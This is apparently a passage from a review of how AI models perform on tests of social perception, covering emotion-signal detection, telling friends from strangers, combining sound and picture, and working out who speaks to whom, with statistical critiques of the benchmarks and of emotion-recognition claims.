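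A separate test uses sound alone and covers six of the signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the general models with 54.0. Post-training raised Qwen2-Audio from 28.7 to 58.1, but its lead over Gemini could be due to chance (the interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1). This test leaves out four signals and raters judged its clips separately, so the higher scores don't show that models detect signals better by sound than by sight.

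### Muting the clip and blacking out the picture

Ravi and colleagues tested whether the post-trained video model depended on sound or picture by removing one at a time. Its score fell from 44.0 to 22.1 when they muted the clips and to 15.4 when they replaced every frame with a black one, so it clearly used both. It judged engagement slightly better without sound (63.5 against 58.4), but much worse without the picture (14.1).

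The two lower scores are not reliable measures of how much the picture and the sound each contribute, because the model had not learned to handle silent or black clips. With black frames, it named no signal on 92% of the clips. A model trained from the start on sound alone might answer far more of them correctly. Giving the same answer for every clip could also beat both scores, since the best such answer scores 39.1 on 313 of the test clips.

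### Why the raters' score is not a ceiling

That fixed answer also complicates the comparison with people. Five trained raters each judged the same 313 clips and averaged 38.9, with a 95% interval of 34.9 to 42.6. They did no better than a program that gave the same answer every time without using the video or sound. The program had an unfair advantage, since the researchers picked its answer after checking which one would score best on these clips. Still, the result shows how much response bias alone can raise a score.

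Muse Spark scored higher than the raters (40.9 against 38.9), but this doesn't show that the model perceives people better. The model's score covers all 2,372 clips, and the raters' covers only 313. The raters' figure is also an average of individual scores, while the reference combines the marks of at least three people. Ravi and colleagues did not score the five raters' pooled answer, which would have been a better comparison with a human crowd.

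The reference raters also watched whole recordings, between about 30 seconds and three minutes long, so they could learn how a person normally spoke. The five later raters saw only the short clip that the models received. A pause that looks like hesitation in a ten-second clip may be part of the speaker's usual manner. This could help explain why the five raters named at least one signal in 53% of the clips for which the reference had none. The models lacked the same context, and some of the reference answers may be impossible to work out from the clip alone.

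Individual raters varied widely too. Four people who heard only the sound of 391 clips scored between 30.7 and 44.5, with an average of 40.6. Answering "confidence" and "hesitation" for every clip, the best fixed answer, scored 36.2, and the difference between that and the raters' average could be due to chance. Ravi and colleagues therefore don't rank people against models or treat the human figures as a ceiling. A model could exceed both figures by learning the reference raters' conventions, and the post-trained model had thousands of examples to learn them from.

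### Whether expressions reveal emotions

All these tests compare a model with observers, and observers may be wrong about what someone feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, has long argued that facial movements do not reliably reveal emotions. She said companies that sell emotion recognition "can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger." She and four other scientists from rival theoretical camps reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). They spent two years on more than 1,000 studies and reached a consensus, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*.

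A scowl would reveal anger only if people scowled most of the time when angry and seldom otherwise, and neither seems to be true. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Barrett's recent work, says that in Western studies people scowl in only 35% of angry moments. *What's Not Written on Your Face* gives the example of someone scowling at a book, who may be infuriated by its message or struggling to follow a piece of wordplay.

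Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time, and scowls during 35% of that time and 5% of the remaining time. Angry scowls then take up 0.35 × 10% = 3.5% of the time and other scowls 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%. If a program detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one anger, 44% of its labels would be correct. If the person scowled during only 1% of the time they weren't angry, 80% would be correct. In both cases the program would miss 65% of the anger, because the person wouldn't be scowling.

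Better emotion-recognition software may not settle the debate about what emotions are. InternetUA reports that a 2026 article by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* compared machine-learning studies from two opposing camps. One holds that emotions are built into the brain and have universal expressions. The other, which Barrett helped to found, holds that the brain constructs each emotion in the moment from context and past experience. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the programs had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had put into them. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. A program with a fixed list of emotions can only output emotions from that list, so its results are poor evidence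 that the list is right.

Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed brain imaging data from a study that had linked patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. When they made fewer assumptions about how the data were structured, they no longer found those links and instead saw large differences between individuals. This supports the warning about assumptions, though Barrett co-wrote the paper and the data concerned brains rather than expressions.

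Other evidence suggests that faces do contain some information about specific emotions. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes a system that filmed people while they watched videos intended to be neutral or to cause disgust, joy, fear or sexual arousal. The system identified the type of video 43.62% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But it used infrared and thermal cameras to measure changes such as blood flow and temperature, some of which no viewer could see, so the result does not show that an ordinary video of someone's expression would have been enough.

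Some scholars doubt that a single experiment could decide between the camps. *The theory of constructed emotion* calls the two theories irreconcilable and says they need to be evaluated with different methods. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that Barrett and Ekman, a leading defender of basic emotions, disagree less than they think, because each refutes a view the other does not quite hold. Barrett's team proposes testing the same varied data under both theories, and expects AI to become more reliable if it considers voice, words and context.

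### Perceived signals as the answer

Many computer scientists reply that they never claimed their systems could read feelings. Rosalind Picard, whose book *Affective Computing* gave the field its name, told EMBS that "we are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience". She said the systems detect signals that an underlying emotion might influence. Ravi and colleagues likewise describe their labels as the perceptions of trained observers, so a high score shows agreement with those observers, not necessarily with the speaker's actual state.

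A score on MELD or Social Signal Bench can be used to compare models with people, but it doesn't show how accurately a model detects whether someone is actually angry or stressed.

The reply also works better for some signals than for others. Social Signal Bench defines hesitation as a disruption in speaking or responding, which a viewer can more or less observe, but a viewer has to infer stress, which it defines as tension, anxiety and an effort to stay in control. The definitions of the four signals that raters agreed on least (stress, scepticism, interest and uncertainty) all refer partly to a person's thoughts or feelings. Frustration is an exception, since raters agreed more about it, but the pattern is roughly what Barrett's argument would predict.

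The distinction also does not protect people once someone acts on the output. InternetUA describes the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze were signs of guilt. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can establish guilt from a face helped to stop the execution in 2022, although an appeals court refused to overturn the verdict in 2026. A model that matched the Ranger's perception exactly would have scored well on agreement with observers and repeated the same inference. The release terms of Social Signal Bench prohibit high-stakes decisions about individuals, but similar programs are already used in recruitment, therapy and the care of people who cannot speak.

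## Whether models gain from sound and sight as people do

Muting a clip or blacking out its picture can show that a model relies on the sound or the picture, but not whether people rely on it as much. Girard and colleagues tested both models and people in FriendBench, where the task is to judge whether two people had met before. They presented the same 96 conversations as transcripts, as sound, and as video with sound.

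### Keeping the topic the same

In free conversation, the words often reveal whether two people know each other, because friends mention shared memories and strangers ask about each other's jobs. The researchers therefore used only recordings of an ice-breaker game from Seamless Interaction, a large collection of filmed conversations. One player asks a question, such as whether the other would rather fly or be invisible, and they discuss the answer. Friends and strangers talk about the same kind of thing in the game, so the main evidence of whether they know each other is how they talk.

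The game always came first in a recording session, so strangers had not got to know each other during another task. Girard and colleagues left out scenes in which participants acted an assigned relationship. They chose equal numbers of acquainted pairs and strangers from each of three recording sites, and did the same for same-gender and mixed-gender pairs, so neither the room nor the players' genders indicated whether they knew each other. Nobody appears in more than one pair, because a viewer who recognised someone from an earlier clip could have used that as evidence.

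A separate group of about 90 people rated each version, and each person judged 32 pairs. The models received almost the same instructions as the people. The study counts 26 models, but some are the same model with a different input or setting. Nine worked from transcripts, twelve from sound and five from video with sound.

### Accuracy with each added channel

| Percentage correct | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
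|---|---|---|---|
| Average single rater | 49.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Human crowd (majority answer) | 51.0 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Best model for that version | 56.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With only the transcript, people were guessing and no model reliably did better than chance, which is good evidence that the answer could not be inferred from the topic. In an analysis that allowed for differences between raters and between pairs, sound raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.9), and seeing the pair added another 4.5 (1.9 to 6.8). Pooling the raters' answers helped most with video, where it added 11 points, and hardly at all with transcripts, where the individual answers were mostly guesses.

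The best model score also rose with sound but stayed the same with video. Girard and colleagues conclude that the strongest models make too little use of visible behaviour. However, the bottom row of the table combines scores from GPT-4o mini for transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro for sound and Gemini 3.5 Flash for video. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at each step, much as people did, from 55.2% with transcripts to 63.5% with sound and 66.7% with video. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 66.7% with sound to 57.3% with video.

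The human gains are also based on far more data. The video raters made about 2,900 judgements in total, whereas each model made 96. For a model, a gain of 4.5 points is only about four clips, which could easily be chance. The study shows that people benefit from seeing the pair, but it can't rule out a similar benefit for a particular model. If the Gemini models sampled these clips at their default rate, they received about 20 frames of each pair and would have missed many nods and glances.

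### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory measures response bias separately from the ability to tell friends from strangers. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer an impression of how familiar the two people seem with each other, and that the viewer answers "familiar" when this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions from acquainted pairs and from strangers form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. Response bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two centres.

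Let *H* be the share of acquainted pairs that the viewer calls familiar, and *F* the share of strangers that the viewer calls familiar. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve (*z* of 50% is 0, and *z* of 84% is about 1). A *d*′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell the groups apart. A positive *c* means the viewer leans towards "stranger".

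The best video model recognised 20 of the 48 acquainted pairs and called 4 of the 48 pairs of strangers familiar. A standard correction adds a half to each count and one to each total, because *z* is infinite for shares of 0% and 100%. This gives *H* = 20.5/49 = 0.418 and *F* = 4.5/49 = 0.092. The corresponding positions are −0.21 and −1.33, so

*d*′ = −0.21 + 1.33 = 1.12, and *c* = −½ (−0.21 − 1.33) = 0.77.

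The human crowd had a *d*′ of 1.16 and a *c* of 0.06. The model separated friends from strangers about as well as the crowd did, but it needed much stronger evidence to answer "familiar". Without bias, a *d*′ of 1.12 would give about 71% accuracy on a balanced set, so the bias accounts for nearly all of the five-point gap between the model's accuracy and the crowd's.

Comparing *d*′ across versions also shows more accurately what each channel added, because a shift in bias can't be mistaken for a gain or hide one.

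| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single rater | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Human crowd | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, minimal reasoning | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, high reasoning | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

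From sound to video, three of the five model entries improved and two got worse. Their average sensitivity (*d*′) rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, while the crowd's rose by 0.48. This supports the researchers' conclusion better than the best scores do, but the evidence is still not strong, because with 96 clips each model's *d*′ has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 either way.

The models' biases were often extreme and differed in direction. Voxtral, a small audio model, called every pair familiar. Qwen2-Audio answered "stranger" for every pair it agreed to judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned towards "familiar" with sound alone and towards "stranger" with video. Girard and colleagues therefore doubt that the models had simply learned that most people filmed together are strangers, since that should make them all lean the same way.

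The raters' balanced answers may partly reflect how the study was run. Nobody told the raters that half of the pairs were acquainted, but each rater judged 32 clips in a row and could compare them, which may have evened out the answers. Each prompt to the models contained only one clip. Girard and colleagues also used only one prompt wording, and a different one might have shifted the models' thresholds.

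### Whether the best model equals the crowd

Girard and colleagues say the best models "have drawn level with the human crowd" on accuracy, because the gap between the best model and the crowd was not statistically significant for any version (*p* above .4 each time). But 96 pairs are enough to detect only a large gap. The 95% interval for the best video model is 57% to 75%, and the same formula gives about 62% to 80% for the crowd.

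The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the clips that one side got right and the other got wrong. If there were 35 such clips in the video version, the crowd would have needed to get at least 24 of them right for a significant result, a lead of 13 clips or 13.5 percentage points. The actual lead was five clips. Under the same assumption, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in the model's favor to 17 points in the crowd's. Showing that the two are within five points of each other would take about 400 pairs of results, even if they scored the same.

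Choosing the best model after seeing the results also favours the models. If nine models guessed at random on 96 clips, the best would score nearly 58% on average, which is more than the best text model scored. The best scores for sound and video are too high to explain this way, but they would probably drop somewhat on new pairs.

Only three of the 26 entries beat chance individually: Gemini 3.1 Pro with sound, Gemini 3.5 Flash with sound, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with video. After a strict correction for testing 26 entries, Gemini 3.5 Flash's result with sound would no longer be significant. The other models in the study showed no reliable ability to do the task, so any parity with the crowd applies only to these two Google models.

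One ordinary viewer is an easier standard than the crowd, since only one of the 92 video raters scored higher than the crowd. The best models compare well with an ordinary viewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash had twice the average rater's sensitivity on video.

### The pairs that misled both

Accuracy differed six to seven times as much between the pairs being judged as between raters. With sound or video, raters who scored higher on a questionnaire about their own social intelligence were no more accurate. Pairs that were hard to judge in one version tended to be hard in the others, with correlations from .33 to .61. Some pairs misled most people in all three versions. For one pair of strangers, raters had an estimated 22% to 32% chance of answering correctly, depending on the version.

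Taken together, the models had trouble with many of the same pairs as people. Because people and models lean towards different answers, Girard and colleagues removed the difference between acquainted pairs and strangers before correlating human and model accuracy. The correlation was .61 for transcripts, .58 for sound and .44 for video.

Neither people nor models could tell friends from strangers by the words in a transcript, but surprisingly, they still tended to agree on which transcripts seemed to come from friends. They were apparently responding to some of the same features, which were poor evidence of whether the speakers had met. Finding the same transcripts difficult therefore does not prove that people and models share a skill, because they may share a stereotype of how friends talk.

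The agreement is also weaker for individual models. For the best model in each version, the corresponding correlations were .24, .26 and .47. Girard and colleagues did not remove particular cues from the clips, so it is unclear whether people and models relied on timing, laughter, tone or something else.

### Joint input in general audio-video tests

FriendBench covers only one judgement, but other tests measure the benefit of sound and picture together over a wide range of questions. A common measure is

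gain = score with both − the higher of the two single-channel scores.

A model that ignores the weaker channel has a gain of zero. If the weaker channel misleads it, the gain is negative.

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same content in different forms, such as a picture of a dog, a recording of its bark and the words "dog barking". Its multiple-choice questions cover recognition, space, time, language and general knowledge. The study also gave three Gemini models the sound and picture together, but the people who answered a sample of the questions received only one form at a time.

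| XModBench, % correct | Sound | Picture | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.7 | 85.2 | 79.8 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 88.6 | 89.8 | +1.2 |
| People | 92.4 | 95.6 | not tested | not tested |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with sound and picture together than with the picture alone, so adding sound must have led to wrong answers on some questions. The other two models gained slightly, but this is less informative because sound and picture carry the same content and the picture alone was usually enough. The models differ more clearly from people in hearing. People did almost as well with sound alone as with pictures alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 18 points worse with sound. When asked to name the emotion in a dialogue, it scored 61% from the speech and 75% from silent video with a transcript.

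How much models gain from combining sound and pictures depends heavily on the questions. On the multiple-choice questions in *MMOU* (2026), which are about long videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.1% from sound, 39.9% from pictures and 57.5% from both. Qwen3-Omni gained nothing from having both on those questions, but on the open-ended ones its score rose from 1.62 with pictures alone to 2.81 with both. In *OmniPro* (2026), all five models tested did better with both than with either one. In *VideoOdyssey* (2026), however, Gemini 3 Flash did best with pictures alone and worse when it also received sound or subtitles.

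Many audio-video questions don't require both sound and video. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model without sound could answer 45% to 69% of the questions in four earlier tests. For their own test, they kept a question only if a model answered it correctly with both sound and video and failed with either one alone. In one example, a mother says her age, a calendar shows the date, and the model has to work out her year of birth and compare it with the year engraved in a ring.

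On the questions about events within a video, three recent models scored 42% to 50% with both channels, but only 11% to 15% with pictures alone and 16% to 20% with sound alone. Their scores with both channels were 10 to 27 points higher than the share of questions they got right in at least one of the single-channel runs. The screening guarantees some of that advantage, since it removed questions that one channel could answer. Even so, the results show that current models can connect a spoken fact to a visible one.

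Weighing two channels that each suggest an answer seems to be harder for models. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (*What Does the Model See?*, 2026) had six open models classify news videos, hateful videos and sitcom clips that might be sarcastic. The models worked from extracted text (a speech transcript plus any words on screen), from frames with sound, or from both. Text led to different mistakes than frames with sound did. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have scored a median of 0.07 higher than the better input alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

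Giving the models everything at once changed the score by a median of −0.003. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 0.80 on the news questions from the extracted text, 0.75 from frames with sound, and 0.75 from everything, so adding the text to the frames and sound did not improve its score. Judging whether two people are friends is probably more like weighing several sources of evidence in this way than like working out a date from two separate facts.

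*MAVERIX* (Xie, Kuthiala and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, which XModBench does not. Its questions cover 700 videos and have eight possible answers each, so guessing would score 12.5%. A total of 382 people answered a third of the questions.

| MAVERIX, % correct | Sound | Picture | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.3 | 81.4 | 92.8 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 43.8 | 42.1 | 50.2 | +6.4 |
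| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8 | 48.8 | 54.7 | +5.9 |
| Ola | 49.4 | 37.6 | 53.1 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 46.5 | 35.4 | 49.5 | +3.0 |
| EgoGPT | 29.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0.0 |
| VITA 1.5 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 18.5 | −13.9 |

People gained almost twice as much from the second channel as the best of these models did. Xie and colleagues also list a gain of 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, but that came from adding subtitles to the picture. When sound was added instead, the gain was 3.0 points.

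However, most of the human lead came from the picture. With sound alone, people did no better than several models, but with the picture alone they scored at least 32 points higher than any model in the table. On this test, a model that combined sound and picture perfectly would still be far behind people unless it also got better at interpreting the picture.

The second channel helped people more on hard questions, but it helped the models more on easy ones. Compared with the better single channel, people gained 8.7 points on easy questions and 18.2 on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 11.5 on easy questions and 5.3 on hard ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gained 12.4 and 3.3. People gained less on easy questions partly because they already answered 85% of them correctly from the picture, which left little room to improve. The models had plenty of room to improve on the hard questions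 but still gained little.

On videos of social situations, people scored 92.7% with both video and sound, and the best model in the table, Ola, scored 52.5%. The test probably exaggerates gaps between people and models. While writing the questions, Xie and colleagues revised any that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite both answered correctly from the text, the video, or the video with subtitles. This made the questions harder for models but not necessarily for people. The models tested are also old and mostly small, so the scores are a poor guide to the current gap.

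## Working out who is speaking to whom

A viewer in FriendBench gives one answer about a whole conversation between two people. In a group, a viewer also has to link each voice to a face, each utterance to its addressee, and each "she" or "you" to someone in the room. In psychology, the binding problem is the task of linking separate pieces of evidence to the same person or object. The right links can change with every utterance, so a model may recognise every face, voice and word and still misunderstand the conversation.

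### One exchange among four people

Suppose Maya wears camera glasses while playing cards with Ana, Ben and Cara. Cara tells Maya, "I never had the ace." Maya turns to Ben and says, "She's bluffing." Ben asks Maya how she knows, then glances at Ana and asks, "Do you believe her?"

| Utterance | Speaker | Addressee | Person mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never had the ace" | Cara | Maya | Cara |
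| "She's bluffing" | Maya | Ben | Cara |
| "How do you know?" | Ben | Maya | Maya |
| "Do you believe her?" | Ben | Ana | Cara or Maya |

Maya does not appear in her own video, so a model has to infer her part in the game from her voice and from how the others behave towards the camera. The last two utterances are the hardest to tell apart because Ben speaks both, but "you" means Maya in one and Ana in the other. Only his glance and the meaning of his words show that he has turned to someone else. "Her" is still ambiguous, because Ben could be asking about Cara's denial or Maya's accusation.

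### A test of roles and how they change

*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 8,116 questions about who is speaking to whom. Its 24 tasks fall into three levels: who is speaking, whom people are addressing or mentioning, and how these roles change during a clip. Some clips show multiplayer games of accusation and bluff, but most questions use footage from wearable cameras that was labelled for an earlier project, *Talking to Me or Someone Else?* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026). That project labelled about 900,000 frames by whether the wearer was speaking, someone was speaking to the wearer, someone was speaking to another person, or none of these.

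The main score covers 12 core tasks, in which the answer is a specific person, state or change. In the other 12 tasks, the answer is yes or no, or the best description of a clip.

| Core tasks, % correct | Who is speaking | Addressees and references | Changes over time | All core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.74 | 74.47 | 46.94 | 66.35 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B | 54.46 | 52.48 | 22.66 | 45.69 |
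| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking | 47.07 | 53.25 | 31.05 | 45.64 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 36.77 | 48.31 | 37.91 | 41.86 |

Du and colleagues report no human score. People checked the answers to all 40,417 questions, including those used for training, but that doesn't show how often someone watching a clip for the first time would answer correctly. Human scores exist only for other tests of similar skills.

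### Tying a voice to a person

Gemini 4 Argon matched an utterance to the right player in 69.23% of cases, and to the right person in the picture in 67.19%. The best open model, video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B, could tell whether anyone was speaking 86.64% of the time, but it matched an utterance to the right player in only 28.28% of cases and to the right person in the picture in only 23.08%.

People find it easy to match speech to the people they see. *See, Hear, and Understand* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,212 multiple-choice questions that connect speech with visible people, such as what a woman says just before she drinks. People answered 93.74% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.04%. In *AMUSE* (Chowdhury, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people matched utterances to visible speakers correctly 91.02% of the time. The best model without extra cues or training scored 47.74%, where guessing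 would give about 25%. Argon is newer than the models in both studies, but people would probably still score well above its 69% on the MSIU-Bench clips.

Crowded scenes explain little of the gap between AI models and people. Nguyen, Yu and Low (2025) report on the *AV SpeakerBench project page* that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 74.8% in clips with at most two people and 70.9% in clips with five or more.

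In *SocialOmni*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 questions about who said what. Each question combined two possible speakers with two possible statements, giving four options. A model that always recognised the words but guessed the speaker would score 50%. Only Qwen3-Omni (74.65%) and its reasoning version (67.65%) did better.

Even Qwen3-Omni's score is weak evidence that it matches voices to faces. It scored 71.45% with sound alone and 37.05% with video alone, and adding video to sound raised its score by only about three points. The voice and words may often have been enough to rule out the wrong speaker. The Gemini models scored between 34% and 48%, but they received frames without sound, and GPT-4o (35%) received frames and a transcript. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they could match voices to people.

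Most models lack information about the direction a sound comes from. *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) measured this direction with several microphones and marked it on the video frames. On 9,498 utterances from meetings and from conversations recorded with smart glasses, the marker raised a vision-language model's accuracy at naming the speaker from 54% to 74%. When the researchers used the marker from a different utterance, accuracy in the meetings fell to about 35%, below the score with no marker, so the model was clearly following the marker. But choosing the person seated nearest the measured direction was right about 80% of the time in the meetings, so the model added little to the measurement.

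Sound direction is also an imperfect guide to who is speaking. In another collection, where two people sometimes spoke at once from almost the same direction, it identified the right face for only 59% of speech segments. A program that analyzed faces and lips did so for 95%.

### Finding the addressee

Marking the speaker raised accuracy at naming the addressee by only about two points. Lobandi and colleagues traced the difficulty to deciding whether a remark was for one person or the whole group. Even with gaze annotated by people, simple classifiers were right only 56% to 63% of the time on this decision, where guessing would give 50%. When the remark was already known to be for one person, a rule based on turn-taking and attention picked the right person 79% of the time.

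Gaze often doesn't show who is being addressed. Speakers looked at their addressee in 45% of utterances meant for one person. The vision-language model was about as accurate at naming the addressee from the transcript alone as from the transcript and picture.

Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, compared people and models on 347 utterances from four-person meetings. People named the right addressee 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4%, a statistically reliable difference. Gemini scored almost the same without sound (61.1%) and only slightly worse with neither sound nor picture (59.6%). It relied much more on the earlier conversation, and scored 38.3% without it. When the researchers told it where the speaker was looking, it reached 64.1%, which suggests it had missed some of the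 gaze information in the video.

These human scores may understate what people can do, because the 12 participants were not native English speakers and were watching meetings they had not taken part in. The answer key is also uncertain, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. In an earlier study of the same meeting collection, trained annotators agreed only moderately about who was being addressed, even though they could consult the whole conversation.

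In MSIU-Bench, Argon scored 81.16% at working out whom a pronoun referred to and 82.61% at identifying a person whose name the researchers had removed from a sentence. It did worse at matching utterances to speakers, probably because the words help less with that task. In the card game, a transcript with speakers' names makes it fairly clear that "She's bluffing" refers to Cara, who has just denied having the ace, but it is less help in deciding which voice belongs to which face.

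### Missing a change of addressee

Argon identified the type of change in a clip only 25.90% of the time when choosing among 12 possible changes and "no change". Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the wearer was speaking before or after the change.

| Change during the clip | Recognised by Argon |
|---|---|
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then the wearer speaks | 64.71% |
| The wearer speaks, then someone speaks to the wearer | 58.82% |
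| Someone speaks to another person, then someone speaks to the wearer | 25.00% |
| Someone speaks to the wearer, then someone speaks to another person | 13.67% |

A new voice marks the change when Maya speaks after Cara, but when Ben turns from Maya to Ana, the voice stays the same and a model has to detect the new addressee from other cues. Argon missed most changes of addressee. However, it received only one low-resolution frame per second, so its input may have left out some of the relevant glances. A test with more detailed video could show whether Argon lacked the evidence or used it poorly.

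The models also had difficulty detecting whether anything had changed at all. Du and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about whether a clip contained any change of state, and gave equal weight to clips with and without one. All the models scored between 48.20% and 53.80%, and guessing would give 50%.

### How accuracy can hide a missed category

In one task, models had to say whether the wearer, someone else or nobody was speaking at the end of a clip. Video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B got 79.15% right and Argon 71.66%. But of the 18 clips in which the wearer was speaking, Video-SALMONN recognised only one, while Argon recognised 16.

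The published percentages are consistent with a set of 307 clips, so missing all 18 would lower a model's score by only about six percentage points. They also suggest that someone other than the wearer was speaking in about 245 clips. If so, a program that always answered "someone else" would score about 80% and beat both models, even though an assistant built on it would never detect its owner speaking.

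Balanced accuracy prevents common categories from dominating the score. It is the average of the success rates in the *K* categories:

balanced accuracy = (1/*K*) Σ_k (correct answers in category *k* / clips in category *k*).

Argon's ordinary accuracy at judging whether the wearer was taking part in an exchange was 84.95%, but its balanced accuracy was only about 64%. It recognised 95.74% of the cases in which the wearer was taking part, but only 49 of the 150 (32.67%) in which the wearer was not, and balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates. These figures imply that always answering "taking part" would have given an ordinary accuracy of about 83%, nearly as high as Argon's.

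### What post-training repaired

Du and colleagues trained four open models on 28,332 further questions from the collection. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves its original parameters fixed. Core scores rose by 25 to 31 percentage points.

| % correct | All core tasks, before | All core tasks, after | Changes over time, before | Changes over time, after |
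|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 24.36 | 55.11 | 27.96 | 55.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28.64 | 58.87 | 23.36 | 57.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 28.38 | 59.19 | 32.94 | 70.74 |
| D-ORCA-8B | 37.59 | 62.95 | 17.08 | 66.40 |

All four models overtook Argon's score of 46.94% on changes over time. But D-ORCA improved by only 5.88 points at matching utterances to players and 5.66 points at matching them to people in the picture, which left it more than 30 points behind Argon on both tasks. One reason may be a shortage of examples, since the game recordings used for these tasks supplied less than a quarter of the collection's questions. Another may be that the training changed only the language part of the model, which can't link a voice to a face if the encoders have lost the evidence needed to do so.

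Some of the gains probably came from learning which answers were common. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gained 30.75 points in ordinary accuracy on the core tasks but only 2.60 in balanced accuracy. Gemma gained almost the same in ordinary accuracy but 19.90 points in balanced accuracy, so more of its improvement was genuine. D-ORCA's score for changes over time rose by 49 points on the core tasks but by only 1.3 on the yes-or-no questions at the same level. After training, it still trailed Argon by 16.57 points in balanced accuracy on the core tasks.

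The training and test questions also came from the same two sources. Du and colleagues put each clip in only one part of the data, but they don't describe keeping whole recordings or people separate. The trained models might therefore do less well with unfamiliar groups.

### Judging when to speak

People in a conversation also need to anticipate when the speaker will finish and who will speak next. In the meetings Fukuda and colleagues studied, people correctly predicted whether the speaker would change 75.0% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.6% for always predicting a change. But Qwen3-14B, which had only the transcript and speakers' names, beat people at predicting who would speak next. The transcript covered up to five minutes of conversation, while people had to rely on memory.

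People's results depend greatly on the test. When they had to name exactly one next speaker in the meetings, they were right 47.2% of the time. In AMUSE, they scored 95.03%, while the best model reached 56.73%, even after extra training for such tasks. For AMUSE, Chowdhury and colleagues discarded unclear changes of speaker and took many clips from films, television and online videos, where editing may help viewers guess who comes next. The meeting test included ordinary turns that even attentive listeners could not predict.

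*SocialOmni* tests timing more directly. Models saw each of 200 conversation clips up to a chosen moment and had to decide whether a particular person should start speaking. Annotators answered yes for 128 clips. The most accurate model, VITA-1.5, got 131 clips right (65.5%), only three more than a program that always answered yes (64%).

The models differed greatly in how readily they answered yes. Sensitivity (*d*′), calculated from the published counts as for FriendBench, measures how well each model recognised a suitable moment, separately from this tendency.

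| Model or rule | "Yes" answers out of 200 | % correct | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 167 | 65.5 | 0.51 |
| OmniVinci | 123 | 64.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 118 | 58.0 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without sound | 50 | 52.0 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, with transcript | 49 | 50.5 | 0.56 |
| Yes after a one-second pause | 149 | 63.5 | 0.44 |

VITA-1.5 was 15 points more accurate than GPT-4o but no more sensitive. It gained accuracy by often answering yes in a test where yes was usually right. The sensitivities have margins of error of about 0.4, so none of these models is clearly better than the simple pause rule. Xie and colleagues report no human score for this task, but the annotators' initial agreement on this set of clips was 91.8%.

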